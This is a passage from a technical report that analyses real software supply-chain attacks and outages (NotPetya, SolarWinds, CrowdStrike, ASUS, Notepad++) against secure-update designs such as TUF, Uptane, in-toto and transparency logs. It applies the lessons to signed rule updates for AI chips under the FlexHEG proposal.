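| Took over the update server | Succeeds |
| Published updates containing the backdoor | Fails, because customers' computers reject them |
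| Collected registration numbers and passwords | Fails, because the backdoor is not installed |
| Forwarded update traffic to France | Succeeds, but cannot deliver a forged update |
| Sent NotPetya as a command | Fails, because there is no backdoor to run it |

Under TUF, the attack fails on 14 April, when the attackers publish the first tampered module. If they leave the targets metadata unchanged, the module's hash does not match the one listed there, and the updater discards the file. If they change the listed hash, they invalidate the metadata's signatures. They can use the server's keys to sign a new snapshot and timestamp that point to the altered metadata, but the updater still rejects it because the targets keys have not signed it. Paragon Initiative Enterprises, a company that builds secure update systems, makes the same point about any updater that requires an offline signature.

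TUF could have prevented the attack on 27 June only by keeping the backdoor from being installed. Once installed, the backdoor fetched and ran its commands without using the updater, so TUF's checks would not have applied to them.

With the server's two keys, the attackers could still have frozen updates by replaying an old targets list until it expired. M.E.Doc had 14 updates between 14 April and 22 June, about one every five days, so a two-week expiry would have been reasonable.

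New customers would have had less protection. An updater gets its first root file with the program, so anyone who downloaded the whole program from the captured server could have received a copy with the attackers' root keys in it.

Fetching offline keys every five days would also have been a burden, so a busy company might have left them on an office computer instead. Cisco Talos concluded that the attackers had access to much of the company's network, so they would probably have found the keys there.

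### If the attackers could change the source code

ESET thought it very unlikely that anyone could have added such a well-hidden backdoor without access to M.E.Doc's source code, and US prosecutors allege that the attackers had that access. According to TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian police seize computers that spread NotPetya*, police said the backdoor might date from 15 May, after someone took over one of the developer's computers.

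Read access to the source code would have shown the attackers where to hide a backdoor, but they would still have needed the targets keys to sign it and get it past TUF. If they could have changed the code, or the computer that compiled it, the developers would have signed the backdoor themselves, as at SolarWinds. The backdoor would then have been in place on 27 June, and NotPetya would have followed as it did.

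Attackers who could do this would also have gained more from controlling the server. The clean update of 17 May seems to have ended most of their access. Under TUF, they could have used the snapshot and timestamp keys to hide that update and keep customers on the signed version with the backdoor until that version's targets metadata expired.

The pattern of updates is the best clue to what the attackers could change. If they had added the backdoor to the developers' shared source code, later updates would normally have contained it too, unless the attackers removed it each time. But it disappeared within two days in May, apparently against their wishes, which suggests that they tampered with individual releases. ODNI's *Software Supply Chain Attacks*, a summary by the US intelligence director's office, also classes NotPetya as a compromise of the deployment stage. CNCF, however, thinks the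 attackers probably also reached the system that stored the source code. ESET found that each tampered module had been compiled on the day of its release or the day before. The attackers could have done that on their own computers or on the company's, and offline keys would have stopped them only if they had used their own.

TUF would therefore probably have stopped the attack as it happened, but the attackers might have adapted. If M.E.Doc's updater checked no signatures, they had no reason to get their code signed. They were already inside the network, and with TUF in place they could have used those two months to try to get their code into what the developers signed.

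### Damage beyond the update channel

Cisco Talos concluded that every initial infection came through M.E.Doc's update system. The malware then spread by itself, exploiting flaws in Windows and using passwords stolen from each computer's memory to log in to others on the same network. According to ESET's *TeleBots back supply chain attacks against Ukraine* (2017), NotPetya reached other countries through the private connections that linked foreign companies to branches and partners in Ukraine.

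NotPetya spread to Heritage Valley, an American hospital group, from another organisation's infected network. The hospitals lost important systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week. TUF could not have protected Heritage Valley once the malware was spreading, because the infection did not arrive through an M.E.Doc update. Rascagneres and Maynor recommend dividing networks into separate parts and installing Microsoft's patch for the Windows flaws. The patch would not have stopped NotPetya from using stolen passwords.

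Estimates of the damage combine both stages:

- Ukrainian police confirmed that the attack had affected more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine, and ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was there.
- The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million.
- FedEx spent about $400 million on recovery at a subsidiary, and an American drug manufacturer spent more than $500 million.
- The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* put the worldwide damage at billions of dollars, and CyberScoop cites estimates of up to $10 billion.

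None of these figures shows how much of the loss came from computers that ran M.E.Doc and how much from the spread afterwards. A secure updater would have closed the route the attackers used, but they had others. ESET reports that earlier in 2017 the same group had broken into a different Ukrainian software company and used its connections to enter several financial institutions.

### Servers that deliver chip rules

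Whoever took over M.E.Doc's update server could decide what its customers installed. Someone who captures a server that distributes rules to AI chips may be able to delay a ruleset or repeat the current one, but they should not be able to write a new one. So the keys that approve rulesets must stay off the distribution servers, and each chip must check the signatures itself. The chips could not rely on staff to step in in time, since the attackers needed M.E.Doc's server for less than three and a half hours on 27 June.

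The signatures must also cover everything that determines the rule. Suppose the approvers signed a ruleset that made each chip download a limit every morning from a server, setting the largest computation it was allowed to run. An intruder on that server could set the limit to zero, or remove it, without changing the ruleset. Like the commands sent to M.E.Doc's backdoor, the new limit would bypass the update checks. The limit should be in the ruleset or in another file that the approvers sign.

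NotPetya had to spread between computers to reach victims who did not use M.E.Doc, but a forged ruleset could reach every governed chip directly, because all of them would take their rules from the same channel.

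## SolarWinds 2020 and CrowdStrike 2024: harmful updates with valid signatures

In 2020, thousands of organisations downloaded a backdoor in updates that the software company SolarWinds had built, signed and released. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of computers by sending them a faulty data file. Both updates came from their real publishers, so a device that checked only their origin would have accepted them.

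### How SUNSPOT altered Orion

Orion is SolarWinds' program for managing computer networks. A build server compiles its source code into the program that customers run. Intruders placed a hidden program called SUNSPOT on that server. *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis by CrowdStrike, which helped investigate the attack, explains how the hidden program added a backdoor called SUNBURST to Orion.

SUNSPOT checked every second whether the server had started compiling anything. If so, it read the compiler's instructions from memory to find out whether the product was Orion. It then checked that one source file was the version the attackers expected, saved a copy, and replaced the file with one containing the backdoor. When the server finished compiling, SUNSPOT restored the original.

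The attackers took care not to break the build, because a failed build would have made the developers investigate. They turned off compiler warnings around their own code. They also seem to have built in a way to stop SUNSPOT without interrupting it while it was replacing a file.

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the attackers never changed the company's stored source code. Anyone reviewing that code would have found nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the compiled program as usual. The Hacker News (2021) mentions preliminary evidence that the attackers had also broken into the company's code-signing systems, but with SUNSPOT in place they did not need to steal a key.

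### Who received the backdoor

In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* traced the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. The company later found that the attackers had been in its systems for at least nine months before their first test in October 2019. *Cybersecurity* (2022), from the US Congress's auditor, GAO, therefore dates the breach to as early as January 2019. It also says the US government identified the attackers as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

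| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Earliest known breach of SolarWinds' network |
| October 2019 | An Orion release contains changes that test whether the attackers can insert code |
| 20 February 2020 | The attackers begin using an updated SUNSPOT to insert the backdoor |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases updates containing SUNBURST |
| June 2020 | The attackers remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
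| November 2020 | The security company FireEye detects intruders on its own network |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack |

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers broke into fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran Orion on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. The attackers apparently had no interest in most of the rest. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), which four US security agencies issued that January, also described follow-up attacks on a much smaller group, including fewer than ten federal agencies. SecurityWeek reports that the government later counted nine agencies and about 100 companies.

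### The same attack against TUF and Uptane

If SolarWinds had used TUF, customers would still have installed the backdoor, even if three of five people with offline keys had to sign each list of updates. In this scenario, the build server gives the signers a compiled program that already contains the backdoor. They calculate its hash, and three of them sign a list containing that hash. The snapshot and timestamp servers then sign their own files. A customer's computer installs the update because it finds enough signatures, a matching hash, expiry dates that haven't passed and a higher version number than before.

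In the SolarWinds attack, no key was stolen, and the attackers did not touch the update channel. TUF does not cover the build, and everything it does cover worked. Its protection against freeze attacks might even have made things slightly worse by helping more customers install the newest version promptly.

Uptane's two repositories would not have helped either, because both would have accepted an image that its supplier had signed without knowing it contained a backdoor. The carmaker might have tested the image on a few vehicles first, but an ordinary test could easily have missed the backdoor, since SUNBURST went unrecognised on customers' networks for months.

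Both frameworks would have helped after the backdoor was discovered. SolarWinds could have removed the bad versions from its signed list and published a clean one, and attackers could not then have used an old list to bring the backdoor back.

### When a threshold helps

A threshold protects against SUNSPOT only if the signers do separate work. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling any given build machine. If five key holders all sign whatever one server produces, the chance that they approve a malicious file is 5% whether the threshold is one or five, because every signature depends on that server.

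Now suppose each key holder compiles the source code on a separate machine and signs only if the result matches the hash of the proposed update. With a threshold of three, the attacker must control at least three of the five machines. If the machines are independent, the chance of that is about 0.12%, the same as for stealing three of five keys. The SolarWinds attackers did not change the stored source code, so one clean rebuild would have produced a different hash and revealed the tampering.

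Somebody must also investigate any difference between the holders' results. Under a three-of-five rule, three signatures are enough even if the other two holders get a different result, so a device would accept the update with no indication that anyone had objected.

Rebuilding cannot reveal a backdoor that is already in the stored source code. Only people or tools that inspect the code can catch it, and they may fail if the backdoor looks like an ordinary mistake. Signers therefore need to both review the source and confirm that the finished file came from it.

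### Reproducible builds and independent co-signers

Compiling the same source code twice often produces two different files, because the compiler may include the time or details of the machine. Developers make a build reproducible by removing these differences, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. The Tor Project's *Glider* proposed comparing several people's builds in 2008, but building software can be slow. In *CHAINIAC*, Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017) cite an estimate of 32 hours to build the Tor Browser on a modern laptop.

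CHAINIAC moves this work from users to a group of independent servers, called witnesses. A required number of developers review and sign the source code. The witnesses check those signatures, and some of them also rebuild the program and compare it with the developers' version. If enough witnesses approve, they produce one joint signature, which a user's computer can check about as easily as an ordinary one. With seven witnesses, five must sign, and the system tolerates two that are faulty or dishonest.

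The witnesses also record each release in a public log. This makes it harder to send a special update only to chosen victims, as attackers did to some users of ASUS computers and the text editor Notepad++. A company that keeps its source code secret can still take part by showing the code only to the witnesses that rebuild it, under a confidentiality agreement.

Nikitin and colleagues tested a prototype on packages from Debian Linux. Each witness needed 5 to 30 minutes of processor time per package, almost all of it for the rebuild. They estimated that a server costing $10 a month could keep up with Debian's security updates, about eight packages a day. Users had to download 16% more data when they refreshed their list of packages.

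Getting identical results was harder. Of the 127 packages the researchers rebuilt, 20 had a different hash from the one Debian had published, even though Debian listed most of the 127 as reproducible. If honest builds differ that often, signers may start to treat mismatches as routine and overlook a real attack. The researchers said their software was not yet ready for production.

SolarWinds adopted a private version of the same idea after the attack. It now compiles its software in three separate environments, each with different login details, and compares the results. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to alter all three builds in the same way. But SolarWinds runs all three environments, so customers must still trust it to compare the builds and act on any mismatch.

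### Signed records of each step

The in-toto framework (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) takes a broader approach, covering every step from writing the code to packaging the finished product. A project's owner signs a layout, a file that lists the required steps, who may carry out each one, and which files should pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. Before installing the product, the user's computer checks that the records match the layout and that each step used exactly the files the previous step produced.

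This would expose an attacker who replaced a file between two steps or skipped the tests. SUNSPOT would have been harder to detect because it worked within a single step. It replaced the source file after compilation had begun and restored it afterwards, so a record made before or after the build would have shown the correct hash. The attackers also controlled the machine that would have made the record, so they could have falsified it.

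The layout can deal with this by requiring several parties to perform the same step and report the same result. If Orion's layout had required two independent builders, SUNSPOT would have needed to infect both. With only one builder, in-toto would have given customers a correctly signed record of a corrupted build.

Torres-Arias and colleagues compared three real installations of in-toto with 30 past attacks and concluded that the installations could have dealt with 83% to 100% of the attacks. At the time, in-toto protected more than 8,000 cloud deployments, and Debian used it in its work on reproducible builds. The monitoring company Datadog combined it with TUF in version 6.10 of its software, using TUF to deliver updates and in-toto to show how it had made them.

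### Scudo

Scudo combines in-toto with Uptane. DeLong and Sirish (2023) report in *Uptane Community Endorses Scudo as Automotive Software Supply Chain Security Solution* that a simple majority of Uptane's active members accepted the proposal.

Many car components are too weak to check a full set of in-toto records, so Scudo does most of the checking before an update reaches the car. *Securing Automotive Software Supply Chains* (Moore, Yelgundhalli and Cappos, 2024) places one verifier each at the Image repository, the Director and the gateway that sends updates to vehicles. Each verifier checks the complete records and signs a short summary of the result, and the car checks only these summaries. If one verifier signs a false summary, the others can detect it, as long as at least one is honest.

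The researchers tried Scudo with Toradex, a company that makes small computers for medical devices and industrial machines. Each repository check took an average of 1.33 seconds per image, and the check on the device added 0.21 seconds. Metadata made up about 0.5% of the data sent in an update. These overheads are small, but the researchers measured them on one company's devices rather than a fleet of cars.

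The three verifiers all examine the same records, so they do not provide the protection of three separate builds. If the layout allows a single build server and SUNSPOT has infected it, all three can approve the tampered software even if none of them is compromised. Like in-toto, Scudo needs at least two independent builders, and its published timings do not include the time for a second build. *Advancing Automotive Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) argues that cars still lack good evidence of where their software came from despite Uptane, and proposes adding reproducible builds.

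Rules for AI chips could be easier to protect than Orion, because a ruleset might be short enough for people to read. If the chip used that text directly, the approvers could sign exactly what they had reviewed. If the text had to be compiled first, each approver could compile it separately and compare hashes with little effort. But they would also need to know how the chip would behave when it applied the rules. CrowdStrike did not catch that its software would crash when it processed the 2024 update.

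### CrowdStrike's faulty rule file

CrowdStrike's Falcon monitors computers for signs of an attack through a program called the sensor, which customers install. CrowdStrike frequently sends the sensor small data files, known as channel files, that describe suspicious behaviour, and the sensor checks activity on the computer against them. A channel file therefore works much like a ruleset, since it changes what the sensor does without changing its code.

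CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new kind of rule that the company introduced in February 2024. The definition of the rule had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. This mismatch did no harm in the first four sets of these rules, which CrowdStrike released in March and April, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not try to read the missing value.

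On 19 July it released two more, and one of them had a specific condition in the 21st field. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value, it read memory past the end of its list, because it had no check to prevent this. Windows crashed because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error can bring down the whole computer.

CrowdStrike had several chances to find the mistake. Its automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked the new rules before release but assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. The company relied on the validator and on earlier successful releases, and did not run the new rules in the sensor.

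CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the file crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). About 97% of sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the number online was within its normal weekly variation.

### Staged release

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor's code in stages, first internally, then to early adopters, and then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to channel files, which went to all the relevant computers that were online, so a customer who had delayed new code could still receive new rules at once.

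The July fault appeared the next time Windows reported a certain kind of message between programs. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of computers first and waited, it would probably have seen the crashes quickly and spared the other 99%. A short trial is less useful against a fault that takes weeks to appear or against a backdoor designed to stay hidden.

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing rules to successively larger groups, pausing after each to check for problems. It gave customers more control over when and where they received new rules. It also corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading it, and began testing every field with something other than a wildcard. CrowdStrike now tests every new set of rules before release. Two outside companies also began reviewing the sensor's code.

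Staged releases would create an extra difficulty for approvers of chip rules, because chips outside the first group would keep the old ruleset during the trial, including any loophole the update was meant to close. If the approvers were rival states, they would also have to agree whose data centres should go first. An Uptane-style Director could assign the new ruleset to a small group, but an intruder who controlled the Director could use the same power to keep chosen chips on the old rules.

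### Why rules need the same tests as code

The channel file that crashed the computers was configuration data, not code, as CrowdStrike's analysis stresses. New data can make a program follow a path for the first time and expose a fault that has been in the code for months. Microsoft's certification programme had tested the sensor only with the channel files that existed at the time, so the tests could not show how it would respond to a file written later.

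A new ruleset for AI chips would therefore need testing on every combination of chip model and firmware version still in use. The tests should run the real software that applies the rules, because a separate checking program may be built on mistaken assumptions. They should also include unusual values in every field. The chip should reject a ruleset it cannot interpret instead of crashing.

Five states could each read a ruleset, agree with every line and sign it without noticing that it would stop a particular model of chip from working. At least some of them would need to test the ruleset on their own chips. Otherwise they would all be relying on the manufacturer's test results, just as SolarWinds' signers would have relied on one build server.

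### Undoing an update without allowing rollbacks

CrowdStrike could repair a computer remotely only if the computer stayed running long enough to download the replacement file. Customers had to restart some machines in the hope that the download would finish, and repair others by manually deleting the faulty file. Encrypted computers sometimes needed a recovery key first. An AI chip should start its updater before it applies the ruleset, and keep the two separate, so that a bad ruleset cannot block its own replacement.

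Restoring old rules also conflicts with rollback protection. When a publisher undoes a bad update, the device receives older content with a valid signature, as it would in a rollback attack. CrowdStrike avoided the conflict by putting the earlier rules in a new file with a later timestamp, which the sensor used because it was the most recent.

The same method works in TUF and Uptane, where the approvers can sign the old ruleset again with a higher version number and release counter. CHAINIAC's users would also need the old software reissued as a new release, because their computers install only versions that follow the one they have. Switching off rollback protection during an emergency would be dangerous. Moore and colleagues rely on it after a key theft to stop an attacker from reusing old metadata that still lists the stolen key.

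But reissuing old rules takes time. CrowdStrike needed 78 minutes to find the problem and respond, even though it controlled its own release system. If three of five states had to fetch offline keys, inspect the replacement and sign it, a faulty ruleset could keep data centres idle for days.

The approvers could prepare for this by signing the previous ruleset again in advance as a fallback, with a higher version number than the new one. A server could then release it within minutes. But anyone who obtained the fallback could use it to cancel the new rules on any chip they could reach, because the chip would accept it as genuine. An early expiry date would limit this danger to the first days after an update, when faults are most likely to appear.

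Alternatively, each chip could keep its old ruleset while it tried the new one, and raise its stored version number only after the trial succeeded. If the new rules caused a crash, the chip would return to the old ones on its own. This would suit a door lock, whose owner wants the update to work, but a data centre operator who preferred the old rules could cut the power during every trial so that none succeeded. The approvers could set a date after which the old ruleset stopped working, but if the new one was faulty, the chips would then have no usable rules.

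## ASUS 2019 and Notepad++ 2025: updates sent only to chosen victims

SolarWinds and CrowdStrike sent the same harmful files to every customer who took their updates, so thousands of organisations had a chance to notice. Attackers can make discovery less likely by targeting only a few victims. In 2018, attackers sent malware through ASUS's update tool to a huge number of computers but set it to act on only a few hundred of them. In 2025, attackers diverted the update requests of only a few users of the text editor Notepad++.

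### ASUS Live Update

Most ASUS computers come with Live Update, a program that automatically updates their drivers, applications and firmware. In January 2019, the security company Kaspersky discovered that attackers had used it to distribute a backdoor with a valid ASUS signature. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) describes how the backdoor identified its intended victims.

The attackers inserted their code into a genuine ASUS program from 2015. On each computer, the code hashed every network adapter's MAC address, a number that normally identifies one adapter, and compared the hashes with a built-in list. If it found a match, it downloaded a second program from the attackers' server. Otherwise it did nothing a user would notice. Kaspersky found 230 versions of the malware and recovered more than 600 target addresses from them. Some addresses were not unique, because all users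 of a certain VMware program share the same one, so the attackers sometimes required a second address to match.

The attack ran from at least June to November 2018. Kaspersky found the code on the computers of more than 57,000 of its customers and estimated that it might have reached more than a million users. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) gives a lower figure of about 500,000 computers. ASUS (2019) referred to "a small number of devices", which may be true of the intended victims but not of the computers that received the code.

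In June and September 2018, two users asked on Reddit about an odd "critical" ASUS update that had no name. ASUS advised one of them to scan for viruses. Neither had an official list to compare the update with.

The attackers signed every malicious file with one of two ASUS certificates, which link a signing key to the company's name. ASUS had used the same two certificates to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files. The genuine Live Update files that Kaspersky examined had a different certificate, issued under stricter rules that include hardware requirements. Kaspersky thinks the attackers could not reach the device that held the key for this stricter certificate. It suspects they either copied the two weaker certificates or misused a computer on ASUS's network that had them installed.

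ASUS said attackers had targeted its Live Update servers, and it released version 3.6.8 of the tool with more security checks and stronger encryption. But a month after reporting the attack, Kaspersky found that ASUS was still signing new software with one of the compromised certificates.

### Notepad++

Notepad++'s updater downloaded a small file from the project's server containing the address of the latest installer, then downloaded the installer and ran it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15556*, versions before 8.8.9 did not cryptographically verify either file. Anyone who could change the address could therefore choose which program the user's computer ran.

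The Notepad++ website was on a hosting company's shared server. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), a copy of the project's notices, says the attack began in June 2025. Maintenance on 2 September apparently ended the attackers' access to the server, but they still had passwords for the hosting company's internal services and could have redirected traffic until 2 December. A security expert who investigated thought the attacks had stopped on 10 November. Several researchers believe a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

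AISLE's *The Notepad++ Supply Chain Breach* explains how attackers who have captured a server can choose their victims. The server answers requests from certain networks, such as a target organisation's, with a malicious download address and sends everyone else the genuine one. As with M.E.Doc, encrypting the connection does not help.

Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) reports attacks on about a dozen machines between July and October 2025. The machines belonged to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT company in Vietnam, and individuals in three countries. The attackers changed their malware about once a month, which made it harder to recognise. The number of victims may be higher, since Kaspersky sees only data from its own products.

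The project fixed the updater in stages. Paganini (2025) wrote in *Notepad++ fixed updater bugs that allowed malicious update hijacking* that version 8.8.8 would download installers only from GitHub. Version 8.8.9, which Notepad++ (2025) announced on 9 December, rejects an installer unless its signature and certificate are valid. An attacker could still roll users back to an old signed installer. Version 8.9.2 therefore also checks a signature on the file that contains the installer's download address, according to donho, who posts the project's releases. Even then, an attacker who controls the server could replay an old signed file unless it has an expiry date.

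### The same attacks against TUF

Suppose both publishers had used TUF, with the snapshot and timestamp keys on the update server and the targets keys elsewhere. The Notepad++ attackers controlled only the hosting, so they would have had only the snapshot and timestamp keys. The ASUS attackers could also get valid signatures for their own files, so assume they could have met the targets threshold too.

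| Check on the user's computer | Attacker controls only hosting | Attacker can also get enough targets signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp and snapshot are signed and current | Passes | Passes |
| Enough targets keys have signed the list of files | Fails for a forged list | Passes |
| The file's hash matches the list | Fails for a malicious file | Passes |
| Result | Updates frozen for chosen users | Any software for chosen users |

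TUF's targets check would have stopped the malicious Notepad++ installers. The attackers could still have shown a few organisations an old list until it expired, while everyone else updated normally. The project would have been less likely to hear about this freeze than about one that affected all its users. The September maintenance would not have ended the freeze if the attackers had already copied the online keys.

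Whether TUF would have stopped the ASUS attack depends on the threshold, which is the number of keys that must sign the targets list. If one of the compromised keys had been enough, every check would have passed. TUF's freshness checks would not have helped, because the attackers could have signed a new list and a new timestamp. TUF would also have accepted a program from 2015, because its version numbers apply to the metadata and not to the program.

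If the targets role had required a second signature from the better-protected device, the attack would probably have failed, unless someone at ASUS signed the malicious file by mistake. TUF would also have made recovery easier. Kaspersky says the 3,000 legitimate files made the two certificates very hard to revoke. Under TUF, ASUS could have signed the same list of genuine files with new keys.

### Equivocation

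A threshold does not protect a device if enough key holders misuse their keys, by choice or under coercion. Suppose an intelligence agency orders three of the door-lock company's five holders of targets keys to help it enter one customer's building. They sign two different lists, both numbered 13. One contains firmware that opens the door for the agency, and goes only to that customer's lock. The other contains the genuine firmware and goes to every other lock. The company's servers sign a matching snapshot and timestamp for each list.

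This is equivocation, which means signing different statements for different devices when nothing on either device shows that the other statement exists. On the customer's lock, the signatures are valid, the version number is higher than before and nothing has expired. The two key holders who took no part may never learn of the second list.

The signers can also hide what they did. TUF's targets lists do not contain hashes of earlier lists, so a lock will accept list 14 after either version of list 13. Once the company publishes list 14 to everyone, all the locks will have the same metadata again.

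Requiring more signatures would force the agency to coerce more people, but it would not make the second list easier to detect. States that held the keys for chip rules could use the same method against a rival's data centres. To detect it, devices or people acting for them need a way to compare what they have received. Comparison is harder under Uptane because its Director is meant to sign different instructions for each car.

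### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot change or remove one without leaving evidence. Web browsers already rely on such logs to reveal certificates that a certificate company should not have issued, and Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* credits them with greatly reducing the problem.

The log arranges hashes of its entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row covers the two below it. Suppose the lock company has logged firmware versions 5 to 8. H is the hash function, and a, b, c and d are the hashes of the four entries:

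```
              T4 = H(P, Q)
             /            \
       P = H(a, b)     Q = H(c, d)
        /     \         /     \
       a       b       c       d
      v5      v6      v7      v8
```

The operator signs the top hash, T4, together with the number of entries. Changing any entry would change T4.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. To prove that version 7 is there, the log's server sends the lock two hashes, d and P. The lock calculates c from its own copy of version 7, then Q = H(c, d), then H(P, Q). If the result equals the signed T4, version 7 is in the log. The lock does not need the other entries. In a log with a million entries, the proof would contain about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

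A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since the lock last checked. Suppose the log had three entries at that point and the lock stored its top hash, T3 = H(P, c). The server now sends P, c and d. The lock checks that H(P, c) equals the stored T3 and that H(P, H(c, d)) equals the new top hash, T4. If the operator had replaced version 6 in the meantime, both b and P would have changed, and the server could not find one value of P that satisfied both equations.

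### Independent witnesses

The log's operator could also equivocate by building a second tree for the customer's lock, with the agency's firmware as the fourth entry instead of version 8. The second tree would have a different top hash but would also follow correctly from T3, so both proofs would succeed. Anyone who sees both top hashes can recognize the fraud, because the operator has signed two different trees with four entries each.

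Witnesses make it more likely that somebody will. A witness is an independent party that stores the log's latest top hash, requests a consistency proof whenever the log grows, and signs the new top hash if the proof is correct. An honest witness that has signed T4 will refuse to sign a different tree of the same size. The lock can require signatures from at least k of n witnesses before it accepts a top hash.

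If k of n witnesses must sign each tree, the operator needs 2k signatures to get two trees accepted. Each of the n witnesses can supply one signature, and each dishonest witness can supply a second, so the operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. That means three if five of seven must sign, but only one if four of seven must sign. As with signing keys, a higher threshold also makes updates easier to block.

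Monitors, not witnesses, judge whether an entry is harmful. They are people or programs that read every new entry and raise an alarm if they find something suspicious.

Witnesses have to be easy to run, or too few independent organisations will run them. *Can I get a witness network*, from transparency.dev, describes the ArmoredWitness, a small open-source device that volunteers around the world can plug in and maintain.

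### A log for Debian

*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) proposes a log for APT, the package manager used by Debian Linux. Debian's archive would log the package lists, the source code and the signed file that describes each release. A user's computer would accept a release only with both an inclusion proof and a consistency proof. Monitors would check that an authorised maintainer had signed each source package, and rebuild the programs to make sure they matched their source.

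Hof and Carle also found a way to exploit a log without breaking any of its rules. An attacker working with the archive logs a malicious version 1.2.1 of a package and offers it only to the victim, and the archive then immediately releases a clean version 1.3.0 to everyone. The malicious version is in the log, but hardly anyone has a reason to look at it. To defend against this, Hof and Carle propose publishing releases on a fixed schedule, so that monitors can flag any extra one. Investigators can then find the changed source code in the log and identify the maintainer who signed it.

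To expose a dishonest log, the design uses a second log, run by a different organisation, as a witness. The first log submits each new top hash to the second, and monitors check that all the submitted hashes belong to a single tree. Not every user has to consult the second log, because the first log's operator cannot tell which users will and so risks exposure each time it gives a false answer. The protection fails if both operators collude.

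Hof and Carle tested the system on 3,010 Debian releases from 2015 to 2017 and found many irregularities. A user's computer received about 2.9 KB for an average inclusion proof and 2.6 KB for a consistency proof, including the data needed to set up the connections. Proofs this small would add little to the size of an update for a phone or an AI chip.

### Google's logs for Android

Google keeps a log of the system images for its Pixel phones. Each entry names a version and gives a hash that represents the whole operating system. An owner can connect a phone to a computer and run a program that checks whether the phone's image is in the log. Outside parties check that the log only grows.

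In 2026 Google extended the idea to its own Android apps and the parts of the operating system that it updates separately. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* says that if a Google-signed app released after 1 May 2026 is missing from the log, Google did not intend to release it. This covers a special version made for one person by an attacker who steals Google's signing key or an employee who misuses it. Google is also working to open the system to other developers, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*.

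Pixel owners have to check by hand that their phone's image is in the log, and few are likely to do it. The check also uses a hash reported by the phone's own software, and a malicious image might falsify that hash. The log can still deter an attacker who fears that one victim in a thousand will check, but it does not stop the phone from installing an unlogged image.

### Requiring proof before installation

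A device is better protected if it rejects any update that lacks proof it was logged. The ArmoredWitness updater accepts only logged versions of the device's own firmware, and at startup each stage checks a stored proof before running the next.

Apple applies a similar rule to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that users' devices will send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly logged software. The phone cannot control what Apple installs on a server, but it can withhold the user's data if the server lacks that proof.

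If ASUS's computers had required proof that each update was in a public log (an inclusion proof), the attackers would have had to log every version of the malware they distributed. ASUS could have spotted the first one in June 2018 by comparing the log with its own releases, seven months before Kaspersky found the attack. But the computers would still have installed it, because an inclusion proof shows only that an update is public. Devices could wait a few days after an update is logged before installing it, to give monitors time to object, but this would also delay urgent security fixes.

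Monitors also need the update itself. If a log entry contains only a hash, they can tell that an unknown update exists but not what it does. Approvers of chip rules would have to publish the full text of each ruleset, and a state that wanted to keep a rule secret would have to either publish it anyway or give up the log.

An AI chip could check the proofs offline, since they could arrive in the same package as the ruleset. But a chip that relied on its data centre's operator for these packages could not detect that the log contained a newer ruleset, so it would still need expiry dates to limit how long a freeze could last.

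## The FlexHEG proposal for updating rules on AI chips

FlexHEG is a proposal to add a rule-checking guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to AI chips. It came from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The agency later commissioned three reports, published in 2025, that discuss how states could change the rules on chips already in use.

The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, so it could inspect what went in and out and block computations that broke the rules. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so nobody can trigger it remotely. A malicious update could therefore stop a chip from working, but it could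 not blow the fuses.

The guarantee processor's firmware enforces the ruleset, so changing the rules requires updating the firmware. During assembly, the manufacturer would store the public keys of the approvers, which are the states or other bodies whose signatures count towards accepting a new ruleset.

### Counting signatures

Petrie and Aarne provide pseudocode, an outline of a program, for accepting an update that k of n parties have signed. The program takes the firmware file, a list of signatures labelled with their signers' names, a list of authorised signers and their public keys, and the threshold k. It computes the file's SHA-256 hash, then goes through the signatures, skipping any from signers who are not on the authorised list or have already been counted. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and the signer's public key, and counts the signer if the signature is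 valid. It accepts the firmware once the count reaches k, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

Suppose the approvers are five states, A to E, and four must sign an update. A chip receives two signatures from A, one from an outsider, two from B (one on an earlier draft and one on the final version), and one each from C and D. The program counts A once and ignores the outsider. B's first signature fails because the draft has a different hash, but the second counts. C and D bring the total to four, so the chip accepts the update.

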